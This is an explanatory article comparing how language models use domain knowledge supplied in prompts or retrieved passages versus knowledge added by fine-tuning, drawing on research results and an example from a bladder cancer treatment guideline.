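# Putting Domain Knowledge into Language Models: Prompts and Retrieved Notes versus Fine-Tuning

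## What does it mean to put knowledge in a prompt or in a model's weights?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, which enables them to answer questions on most subjects, including medicine and law. Specialist work usually needs more than this general knowledge. A hospital wants answers that follow this year's treatment guideline, a law firm wants answers based on the statute now in force, and both have ways of working that no public text describes. Domain knowledge means the facts, rules and ways of working particular to a field.

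A developer can include domain knowledge in the prompt with each question, or train the model further so that the knowledge changes its weights, the numbers it uses to compute answers. The choice affects how often the answers are right, how hard they are to correct when knowledge in the field changes, how much the system costs to run, and whether anyone can find out what a particular answer is based on. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where guidelines change often and mistakes do harm.

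### Context and weights

The context is all the text a model reads before it answers, including instructions, documents and the question. The program cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the next steps as a loop. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The program picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be a likely first token. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes the likely second token.

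Those probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, most of them in large tables called matrices. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies the lists by one matrix after another, through many layers, until the last layer produces the probabilities. The intermediate results are called activations. As a model answers, the context grows and the activations change, but the weights stay the same. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the weights don't change even when the model picks up a new task from solved examples in the prompt. The examples have no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include them.

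Training is the step that changes weights. The developer takes a text in which the next token is already there to see, checks how much probability the model gave it, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have raised that probability. For an input *x* and a desired output *y*, training tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the output token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ is the output tokens before it. A target token adds 3.0 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.05, 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and nothing if it was 1. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so training can make an outdated sentence more probable just as well as a current one.

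### A recommendation that disappeared

One such sentence comes from the European Association of Urology (EAU) guideline on bladder cancer that has grown into the muscle or spread. The pocket edition of *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Witjes, van der Heijden et al., 2024) includes this line among the second-line treatments for cancer that has spread: "Consider antibody drug conjugate sacituzumab govitecan." (An antibody–drug conjugate is a cell poison attached to an antibody that carries it to the tumour.) The guideline rates the recommendation "weak". The line appears twice in the table, once for patients who have already had the drug enfortumab vedotin together with a checkpoint inhibitor, a type of immunotherapy, and once for patients who have had platinum-based chemotherapy.

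The US Food and Drug Administration had provisionally approved the drug for bladder cancer in 2021, based on tumour response in a trial with no comparison group. The manufacturer, Gilead, still had to confirm a benefit in a further trial. That trial missed its main goal of longer survival, and in October 2024 Gilead (2024) announced that it would withdraw the approval. In the next edition of *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer*, van der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues (2025) left the drug out of the table. The summary of changes, EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025), gives the withdrawal as the reason, and the 2026 recommendations still omit the drug.

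Gilead kept sacituzumab govitecan's approvals for certain breast cancers, so a model that stopped recommending the drug altogether would make a different mistake. The urologists dropped their earlier advice from the 2025 table without adding a warning against the drug.

### Knowledge as text

As a line of context, the 2024 advice might look like this:

> EAU guideline, 2024. Metastatic bladder cancer, second-line treatment, patient already treated with platinum-based chemotherapy: consider sacituzumab govitecan (weak recommendation).

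The simplest way to deliver such a line is in a fixed document that the developer places in the prompt before every question. The document can be one sentence or a whole book. The full 2024 guideline is about 400,000 characters, or roughly 100,000 tokens, and a model given all of it would process all of it even to answer a question that depends on one row of one table.

A developer can also put a few worked examples in the prompt and leave the model to continue the pattern. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, and that even examples with wrong answers can improve results. Three solved bladder cancer cases would probably get a model to answer in the form "drug, condition, strength of recommendation", but they would be a poor way to convey the list of drugs.

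Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids sending the whole book. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, set out a typical version:

1. Split the documents into short passages.
2. Use a separate model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts of similar meaning, and store the lists as an index.
3. When a question arrives, compute its embedding too, and find the *K* passages whose embeddings match it best. (Ovadia and colleagues tried values of *K* up to five.)
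4. Insert those passages ahead of the question and give the whole to the model.

Each step can go wrong before the model reads anything. In the urology table, for example, the line about sacituzumab govitecan does not name the patients it applies to, because that information is in a heading further up. If the table is split between that heading and the line, the search will return a correct sentence without its condition.

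A model can also write the text. Experience notes are short lessons that a model extracts from past cases, for a search to retrieve when a similar case comes up. A note from a bladder cancer clinic might read: "Before listing options after a relapse, check whether the tumour has been tested for FGFR alterations." *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) reports a small experiment with a similar method, which puts the lessons directly into the standing instruction. With a bare instruction, the model sorted six of eight support tickets correctly by urgency. A second copy of the model then read the failed cases, inferred the rules behind the right answers and wrote them into the instruction, and the score rose to seven. One extra ticket is too little to show how well the method works, but the model gained the new rules through the instruction text, with no change to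 its weights.

### Knowledge as weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In continued pretraining, the developer trains the model on plain domain text, such as the whole guideline, and applies the loss above to every token, with no separate question *x*. The updates to the weights are usually smaller than in the original training because large ones risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

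Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an input and a desired output. Somebody has to write these, because the guideline contains recommendations and no questions. The 2024 advice could become pairs like the following, with an invented patient in the last:

| Input | Desired output |
|---|---|
| Which antibody–drug conjugate does the EAU list for metastatic bladder cancer after enfortumab vedotin and pembrolizumab? | Sacituzumab govitecan, as a weak recommendation. |
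| Fill in the blank: after platinum-based chemotherapy, the EAU's weakly recommended antibody–drug conjugate is ____. | sacituzumab govitecan |
| A woman of 68 has metastatic bladder cancer that has progressed after carboplatin, gemcitabine and pembrolizumab. She cannot take enfortumab vedotin, and her tumour has no FGFR alteration. What remains? | Consider sacituzumab govitecan or single-agent chemotherapy. Both are weak recommendations. |

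Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, did this on a larger scale with American cancer guidelines. They asked a model whether each current recommendation was correct. When it answered no, they recorded the answer it gave instead and had it explain the clinical difference. A stronger model then turned this material into short-answer, fill-in, multiple-select and matching questions about 2,530 patient cases. Clinicians reviewed samples during the work, and in the last audit about one in twenty items still failed. A training set is therefore a rewritten version of the guideline, and the rewriting can introduce errors that weren't in the original.

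Either kind of training can adjust all of a model's weights, which for a large model means storing a complete new copy. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common way round this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix *W* and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In GPT-3, a typical *W* has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. *B* has 12,288 rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 12,288 columns. With *r* = 4, *A* and *B* together have 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 numbers, or 0.07% as many as *W*. Hu and colleagues added such pairs to two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, so they trained about 19 million numbers and kept the original 175 billion frozen. The trained numbers take up a 35-megabyte file, while a full copy of the model takes up 350 gigabytes.

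*B* starts as all zeros, so *BA* is also zero and training begins from the unaltered model. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W*, and the model runs as fast as before. Subtracting *BA* restores the original *W*. Later work often applies the method to more of the network. *BaLoRA* (2026), for instance, gives every linear layer its own *A* and *B*.

The product *BA* has as many entries as *W*, so the update can change every number in the matrix, but only in the restricted patterns that four columns and four rows can produce. Hu and colleagues guessed that such an update is enough to adapt a model to a task, and their results support this for tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. Those tasks mostly require a skill, so the results are weak evidence on whether so small an update can hold the new facts in a guideline.

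### Facts, procedures and style

Domain knowledge includes facts, procedures and style, and a method that suits one may fail with another. An example of a fact is that the 2024 table lists sacituzumab govitecan after platinum-based chemotherapy. A procedure is a step to carry out in the right order, whatever the result. For example, EAU (2024) recommends in the full guideline that clinicians find out a tumour's FGFR status before choosing a later treatment. Style covers the form of the answer, such as the layout and tone of a clinic letter.

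Supervised fine-tuning is well suited to teaching style. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes how LoRA training on less than 1% of the weights taught a 13-billion-weight model to write up consultations as clinical notes. The facts in such a note come from the conversation with the patient, which is in the context. Supervised fine-tuning seems less promising for teaching facts. Ovadia and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, conclude that instruction tuning, the form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches models to follow requests, improves answers overall but does not necessarily add knowledge.

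Wording and knowledge can't always be separated. If a model trained to write more decisively changes "consider" to "give", it misstates a weak recommendation as a strong one.

### Accuracy, revision, cost and transparency

Ovadia and colleagues define a model's knowledge as its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, meaning the share it answers correctly. They count only accuracy above chance, which is 25% for questions with four options. They concede that a model that reasons well can use elimination to answer questions about facts it has never encountered. In medicine, answer keys can also become outdated. Huang and colleagues found that the lung cancer part of one older test now penalizes up-to-date models because its answer key doesn't reflect a change in the guideline.

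Ease of revision covers how much work and time it takes to replace one piece of knowledge, and how likely it is that the model will still give the old answer or get a related one wrong, here the breast cancer advice. Cost includes a one-time expense for preparing documents or training, and a recurring expense for each question, mainly for the tokens the model processes.

Transparency is how far people can see what a given answer rests on, and it is easy to overestimate when the knowledge is in text. Anyone can read a prompt, but they can't tell from it what the model will do. Dingler warns that prompts look self-documenting but aren't, and cites a measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84% to 51% between two versions of the model a few months apart. It can also happen that nobody reads the text. In his own ticket experiment, the automated process accepted a winning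 instruction that included stray deliberation by the model that wrote it and broke off in the middle of a rule. If the guideline line is in the context, a doctor can check that the model had the right sentence, but not whether that sentence determined the answer. That depends on the model's internal computation, which is as opaque in a prompted model as in a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning also removes the readable sentence, since after training no particular weight holds the advice about sacituzumab govitecan.

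A developer can combine prompts and fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model still receives a prompt, as Dingler notes, and that prompt can include retrieved passages. Ovadia and colleagues tested their models unmodified, with RAG, fine-tuned, and fine-tuned with RAG. Other methods convert a written text directly into weights. A urology department could train a model on the form of its letters and the order of its checks, and keep the drug table, which changes every spring, in a document that the model reads each time.

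## Does a model use knowledge better from its context or from its weights?

A fair test gives a model the same information by both routes, and the information has to be new to it. News from after the end of its training is a convenient source. Ovadia and colleagues had GPT-4 write 910 four-option questions from Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023. They put the questions to three models of about 7 billion weights, all trained before those events. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, ran a similar comparison on events of 2024. They used more than 10,000 questions that each require combining several facts, and they added supervised fine-tuning, which the earlier study had left out. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

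| Model and events | Unmodified | Continued pretraining | The same with ten paraphrases | Supervised fine-tuning | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 2023 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | – | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2023 | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | – | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 7B, 2023 | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | – | 87.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 2024 | 27.6 | 32.0 | – | 81.3 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2024 | 27.8 | 32.9 | – | 83.2 | 67.2 |
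| Llama 2 7B Instruct, 2024 | 32.6 | 39.2 | – | 88.4 | 75.3 |

In the 2023 test, RAG beat continued pretraining by a wide margin, and Llama 2 did worse after training than before. The loss fell sharply each time a model began another pass through the passages, a sign that it was memorising sentences, which a model can do without being able to answer questions about them. When Ovadia and colleagues added paraphrases of each passage to the training data, accuracy rose with each one but stayed far below RAG's. The test favoured RAG, because every question came from a single passage in the document store.

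In the 2024 results, supervised fine-tuning beat RAG by 13 to 16 points, which looks like a reversal, but the study's design makes that lead hard to interpret. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each wrote questions about every passage, and Yang and colleagues trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's. The fine-tuned models had therefore practised on other questions about the same passages. They also had a new output layer that only picks an option, while the RAG models saw three worked examples of the format. On QASC, a set of science questions whose facts the models had probably seen before, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 34–46% to 78–87%, which suggests that much of the gain came from practice at the task.

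Continued pretraining, the route that uses the same plain text as RAG, did little in either study.

### Reversals and syllogisms

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided most of these complications by using invented facts. They either placed a whole training set in the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, or fine-tuned the same model on it, and then gave both versions the same multiple-choice questions. (For the largest sets they put only an eighth of the documents in the context, since the documents overlapped and long contexts lowered accuracy.)

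One set consists of one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. Each training sentence puts the name before the description, such as one stating that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gives the description and four names to choose from. The model got nearly every question right with the training sentences in its context, but almost none after fine-tuning on them, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

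The model failed because of its loss function. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed the film" raises the probability of the film after the name, but the loss has no term for the probability of the name after the film. The score fell below chance because the training set also contained a second group of celebrities, whose names appeared both before and after their descriptions. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model always chose a name it had been trained to write after a description.

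Solving a syllogism requires combining two statements. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on 69 such pairs brought the model somewhat above chance, but it did much better with the statements in context. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that word association explains part of the fine-tuned model's success, since a model that has often seen "troff" near "glon" and "glon" near "yomp" may link "troff" to "yomp" without any logic. Association gives wrong answers for most forms of syllogism, for instance when "all" becomes "some".

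Fine-tuning did generalise to reversals in a richer set of facts. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. An article might state the nonsense equivalent of "birds include eagles", and the test might ask whether eagles are a type of bird. The fine-tuned model beat chance, probably because it could also infer the answer from other sentences, such as one saying that eagles have wings. A real guideline also contains many connected statements, so the celebrity test may exaggerate how badly fine-tuning would do on one. Context still worked better than fine-tuning on these reversals. Neither method did well on categories about which the articles gave only a single fact.

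The remedy was to have the model generate the inferences before training. In one version, it generated rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, it used the whole training set together with one target document to generate inferences from the combination. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences brought accuracy close to that of putting the original text in context on the celebrity test, and above it on many of the other tests. The inferences add no new information because they all follow from the original text, but including the reversed sentences gives the loss a term for predicting the name after the description.

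### Training on news

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tested whether models infer the consequences of new facts, as a person who learns that a sprinter has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds infers that Usain Bolt no longer holds the record. They made up 75 plausible news items on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, with five questions about each. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, so the correct answer to a question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28.

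The models came from the Qwen 2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Models with at least 3 billion weights answered most questions correctly when the item was in the context, but did poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. This gap persisted up to the largest model. The two smallest models struggled even when the item was in the context.

Park and colleagues then had each model write its own training data. In the best version, called Self-QA, the model reads an item and writes questions about it, then answers them in a separate conversation with the item again in context. The training examples contain the questions and answers but not the item, so the model learns to answer without the item as it would with it. This is a simple form of context distillation. The researchers generated 1,024 conversations for each one- or two-sentence item. In mathematics and coding, the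 larger models then came close to the accuracy they had with the item in context, but a clear gap remained in the other three subjects.

But the models learned almost nothing when the training conversation began with the news item, followed by the same questions and answers. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing, and the loss may again explain it. A model that has just read the item already gives the right answer a high probability, so the answer adds little to the loss and hardly changes the weights. Textbooks and guidelines tend to define a term once and then rely on the definition for pages, so continued pretraining on whole documents may have the same problem. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that their rewritten training data worked better when they split each document into separate sentences.

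The training could also damage a model's use of context. In many runs, accuracy with the news item in the prompt fell while accuracy without it rose. Longer training often repaired the damage. Park and colleagues could not identify the cause.

### Enough rewriting to overtake retrieval

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Synthetic Mixed Training* that fine-tuning on enough rewritten text can outperform RAG. Their main test used 265 fictional stories, totaling about 1.7 million tokens, with questions that require close reading. They had a 70-billion-weight Llama model rewrite the stories and generate up to 700 million tokens, around 400 times the original text. They then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the result.

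Training on only rewritten documents, or only generated questions and answers, levelled off below RAG. An equal mixture of the two kept improving and reached 67.0%, against about 65% for RAG. Han and colleagues think the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions mainly teach the model to recall facts. In support, they found that adding questions about unrelated medical texts made training on the rewritten documents more effective. Questions about the documents themselves helped more, so those questions must have supplied some facts too.

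When each rewritten document also focused on a particular question, training beat RAG in five of six combinations of two models and three subjects. The average lead was 2.6% in relative terms, or less than two percentage points at this level of accuracy. Training and RAG together beat RAG alone by 9.1%. In contrast, Ovadia and colleagues had found that Mistral scored 87.5% with RAG alone but 83.0% when they also trained it on paraphrases.

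RAG's advantage over training therefore depends partly on how much text the developer is willing to generate. Larger models seem to need less of it. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-weight model would need 102 times the original text to match RAG, and a 1.7-billion-weight model 813 times. They extrapolated both figures from runs of at most 88 million tokens. Even the 32-billion-weight model in the news experiments is small by commercial standards, so it is unclear how the two methods would compare in the strongest models.

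### A law for the gain from each route

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure both routes on one scale. If a model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and certainty costs nothing. The gain Γ of a route is the number of bits it saves compared with the unmodified model without any added text. Averaged over possible datasets and questions, the gain obeys an exact equation:

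$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{Q|Z} \,\|\, p_Z)$$

*Q* is the answer to a new question. *Z* is the memory that the route creates, either the new weights or the key-value cache (the internal state that a model computes from its context). *P* stands for the true probabilities, $p_0$ for the unmodified model's, and $p_Z$ for those of the model with its memory. KL(*P* ‖ *p*) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from *P* with a code based on *p*.

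- The first term is the bits stored. It measures how much a perfect reader could learn about the answer from the memory.
- The second is the correction of the prior. It measures what the model would save by having the right expectations about answers in general, with no knowledge of the case at hand. This is how solved examples with wrong answers can still help.
- The third is the decoding loss, the amount by which the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction from its memory.

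Suppose a manufacturer's engines each take one of four oils, A to D, with each oil equally common, and every engine has a manual naming the right one. Before reading anything, a model gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. Its average loss on the right answer is then (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. Giving each oil the correct probability of 1/4 would reduce the loss by 0.25 bits, and reading the manual can remove the remaining 2 bits.

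With the manual in its context, the model has both bits in memory. It gives the right oil a probability of 84% instead of 100%, so it loses 0.25 bits. Suppose a fine-tuned model has retained only 1 bit, which is whether the oil is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. The best prediction from that bit would be 50% for each oil in the pair, but the model gives them 42% each, so it also loses 0.25 bits.

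| | Manual in context | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits stored | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Correction of the prior | + 0.25 | + 0.25 |
| Decoding loss | − 0.25 | − 0.25 |
| Gain | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The equation follows from algebra and holds for any model, so it isn't enough to predict which route will work better. The predictions come from upper limits on what each route can gain. Because the decoding loss is never negative, a route can gain at most its stored bits plus the correction of the prior. Context can store only what the text in the model's window reveals about the answer. Fine-tuning can store only what the training data reveal, and no more than the trained parameters can hold.

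Measuring the gain from one method can therefore be enough to choose between them. If the manual is so long that the page about oil falls outside the window, context can gain at most 0.25 bits, so a measured gain of 1 bit from fine-tuning shows that fine-tuning is better. If the trained parameters can hold only 1 bit, fine-tuning can gain at most 1.25 bits, so a measured gain of 2 bits from context shows that context is better. When the whole manual fits and the cache retains it, fine-tuning can beat context by at most the decoding loss in context, which is 0.25 bits here.

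Chlon and Huang checked these certificates on a very small transformer, with 104,194 weights, that solves regression problems from examples. They could issue a certificate in 25 of 64 comparisons, and in all 25 the certified method also did better when measured. Context did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits when all the examples fitted into the window. When the window had room for only eight examples, fine-tuning did better once there were 128 to learn from.

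The certificates rest on assumptions that a hospital or law firm could rarely verify. The examples and the new question must be independent draws from the same task. Each memory must come from the data alone, with no other link to the answer. Someone must also know exactly how many bits of information the data contain about the answer, which is possible for a designed problem but hardly for a real guideline. The certificate for context would also never settle the comparison if its ceiling were based on file size, because even the small LoRA file for GPT-3 holds 280 million bits, far more than any one question needs.

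For ordinary use, Chlon and Huang offer a test that needs only new questions and the probability each route gives to the right answer. It works like a series of bets, with a stake *S* that changes after each question:

$$S_{\text{after}} = S_{\text{before}} \times \left(1 + \frac{b\,d}{c}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of bits by which context beats the trained model on that question, *c* is the most bits it could lose by, and *b* is the share of the stake to bet, fixed before the question arrives. The stake starts at 1. If context is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 40 and conclude that context is better. A second series of bets tests whether the trained model is better.

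Chlon and Huang compared the two routes this way on only one language model, GPT-2, from 2019. Over 64,000 simulated series of questions, the test picked the better route 61,948 times and the worse one 4 times. On four Shakespeare passages that fitted entirely into the context window, fine-tuning did better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Chlon and Huang attribute this lead to fine-tuning correcting the model's prior, which GPT-2 had not fully done from the context. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning is good at teaching style.

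A model can score better in bits without giving more correct answers, because the score also rewards well-calibrated confidence. In one of the tests on tabular data, the model that read its examples in context scored better in bits, although the trained model got slightly more labels right.

### Long and noisy contexts

A long context can also make a model less accurate, even when everything fits. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tests in which most models lost accuracy as the input grew, even with little or no distracting text. Exceptions included a mathematics test on which Gemini 2.0 did better with 30,000 tokens.

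Stronger models seem to cope better with irrelevant text. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, used BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple statements about people, rooms and objects in the text of books, with up to 32,000 tokens in this experiment. He shortened each text to a quarter of its length in two ways. One cut out the middle without regard to content. The other removed only book text and kept every relevant statement. The scores are percentages, and the full text has two where separate runs differed:

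| Model | Full text | Quarter left, middle cut out | Quarter left, relevant statements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5–33.3 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7–72.5 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1–93.3 | 30.8 | 95.0 |

Removing irrelevant statements helped the two weaker models and made no significant difference to the two stronger ones. Losing relevant statements hurt all four far more than keeping irrelevant ones did. GPT-5.5 gained less than 2 points from a perfect selection and lost 61 from a blind one. For a strong model, a search that returns a few useless passages therefore does much less harm than one that misses the right passage. The pattern was less clear on a test with long conversations, where Sonnet lost 11 points although Arjmandi had removed only irrelevant turns.

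Unfamiliar words can also make context less effective. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, Gemini's accuracy with the full set in context dropped considerably. Product codes and rare technical terms might cause similar trouble, though the researchers did not test any. The advantage of context depends on the model too. The smaller Gemini Flash-8B did worse on syllogisms with the documents in context than after plain fine-tuning.

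### Combined facts and procedures

A model can have every fact in its context and still fail to combine them. In Arjmandi's tests with 32,000 tokens, Opus 4.7 correctly answered nearly all questions that depend on a single statement but almost none that require three. Fine-tuned models also have difficulty combining facts, as the syllogisms showed, but Arjmandi did not test any.

To test how models learn procedures, Lampinen and colleagues invented rules for rewriting mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on calculus, such as turning *b*ˣ into *x*ᵇ and "sin" into "meep". They then tested the model on combinations of rules it had not seen together. With only a few solved examples, the model was more accurate when the examples were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. As the number of examples grew, accuracy in context hardly changed, while accuracy after fine-tuning steadily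 improved. A firm with thousands of worked cases may therefore benefit more from fine-tuning than one with a short manual, although the researchers call this experiment preliminary.

Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each example named the types of expression involved before giving the answer. Naming them after the answer did not help. The benefit probably came more from the model naming the types as a step in working out the problem than from learning the rules more deeply.

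Realistic procedures are harder. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 expert-written tasks, each with a context that supplies knowledge the models had not seen in training. The tasks include applying unfamiliar systems of rules and carrying out multi-step procedures. The best model in the original evaluation, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, but this figure is dated because newer models have since replaced it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for making better use of the context brought only limited gains over supplying the full text. These low scores suggest that models cannot apply everything they read. They don't show that fine-tuning works better, which would need to be tested on the same tasks.

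### False answers after training on new facts

A model that learns new facts through fine-tuning may start to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 8 billion weights. They first asked each model short questions about facts from Wikipedia, such as the capital of a country, to find which ones it always answered correctly and which it never did. They then trained it on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on known facts left out of the training data.

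In the first pass or two through the data, the smallest Qwen model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on facts about invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes as names. The new facts' resemblance to old ones mattered much more than their number. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million facts about places with name-like names, but by at most 4 points after a million facts about places with random codes.

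Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as one shared table. It represents each subject by a list of numbers *k* and each possible answer by a list *u*. Learning the new answer *a* for a new subject also changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject, by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where η is the size of the training step and ū is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets measure how far two lists point in the same direction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece thus pushes Milan towards Greece as well, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random code gives the same push, but its list has little in common with Milan's. Specialist knowledge is full of near neighbours, such as drugs in the same class or successive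 versions of a statute, and may be especially prone to such interference. Kaplan and colleagues tested only places in this part of their work.

Two remedies worked well. If the model needs only the format, the developer can train just its attention layers, the parts that pass information between tokens. Accuracy on the other known facts stayed at 93%, and the model learned almost none of the new ones. If the model needs the new facts, the developer can penalize it when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2 and barely affected the learning of new facts. LoRA did not protect known facts as well, even though it freezes the original weights.

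Training can also make a model more likely to guess about facts it never learned. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke the answers in a general training set into single claims and tested Qwen 3 4B to find which claims it had already learned. They then built versions of the set with the same questions but different shares of already-learned claims, trained the model on each version, and had it write biographies of 500 people. An automatic fact-checker compared the biographies with Wikipedia.

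| Share of known claims in training | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Supported claims in total | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims was more reliable largely because it declined to write about people it knew little about. It also produced fewer true statements in total. Training on half a set of unfamiliar claims did about as much harm as training on the full set, so removing a few of them may not be enough.

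Becker and colleagues conclude that training on unfamiliar claims teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan and colleagues found that this explanation fit their own results poorly, because a model should learn to guess just as easily from random codes as from realistic names. The findings are compatible because one concerns facts the model knew and lost, and the other mostly concerns people it had never known well. A company that only wants to teach a model the style of its letters can limit both problems by choosing training examples whose facts the model already knows or can read in the prompt.

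## What have direct comparisons in medicine found?

Researchers comparing the two approaches in medicine began with exam questions. MedQA, a standard set, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which typically describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. The model picks one of four options, so its score is the percentage it gets right and doesn't depend on wording. In 2023 the leading score was 86.5%, achieved by Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 for medicine.

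### A medical model against a general one

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, beat that score with GPT-4 and no medical fine-tuning. Their prompting method, Medprompt, works like this:

1. Before the test, GPT-4 answers a bank of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The program throws away every question that GPT-4 gets wrong and stores the rest, with their embeddings.
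2. For each test question, the program finds the five stored questions with the most similar embeddings and puts them in the prompt, together with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 reasons through the new question and picks an option. It does this five times with the options in a different order, because it tends to favour certain positions in the list.
4. The most frequent answer wins.

GPT-4 scored 90.2% this way. Worked examples added 2.2 percentage points, written-out reasoning 3.4, and voting over shuffled options 2.2, though these figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the steps. Choosing examples similar to the question probably added only about one point, because GPT-4 scored 86.9% with five fixed examples and no voting, and voting accounts for most of the difference between that score and 90.2%. Replacing GPT-4's own reasoning in the fixed examples with reasoning that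 clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 lowered the score from 86.9% to 83.8%.

Medprompt therefore supplied little medical knowledge. Its prompts contained solved questions but no textbook or guideline passages, and choosing questions similar to the one being answered seems to have helped least. Most of the gain came from getting GPT-4 to make better use of the knowledge already in its weights. The same method raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt on eight other exam sets, including law, accounting and nursing.

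The comparison is weaker evidence about fine-tuning because the two systems started from different models. With five ordinary examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, below Med-PaLM 2, and a medically fine-tuned GPT-4 might have beaten both systems. Both systems also used training questions from the benchmarks. Google fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on some of them, while Medprompt used them as a source of examples for its prompts.

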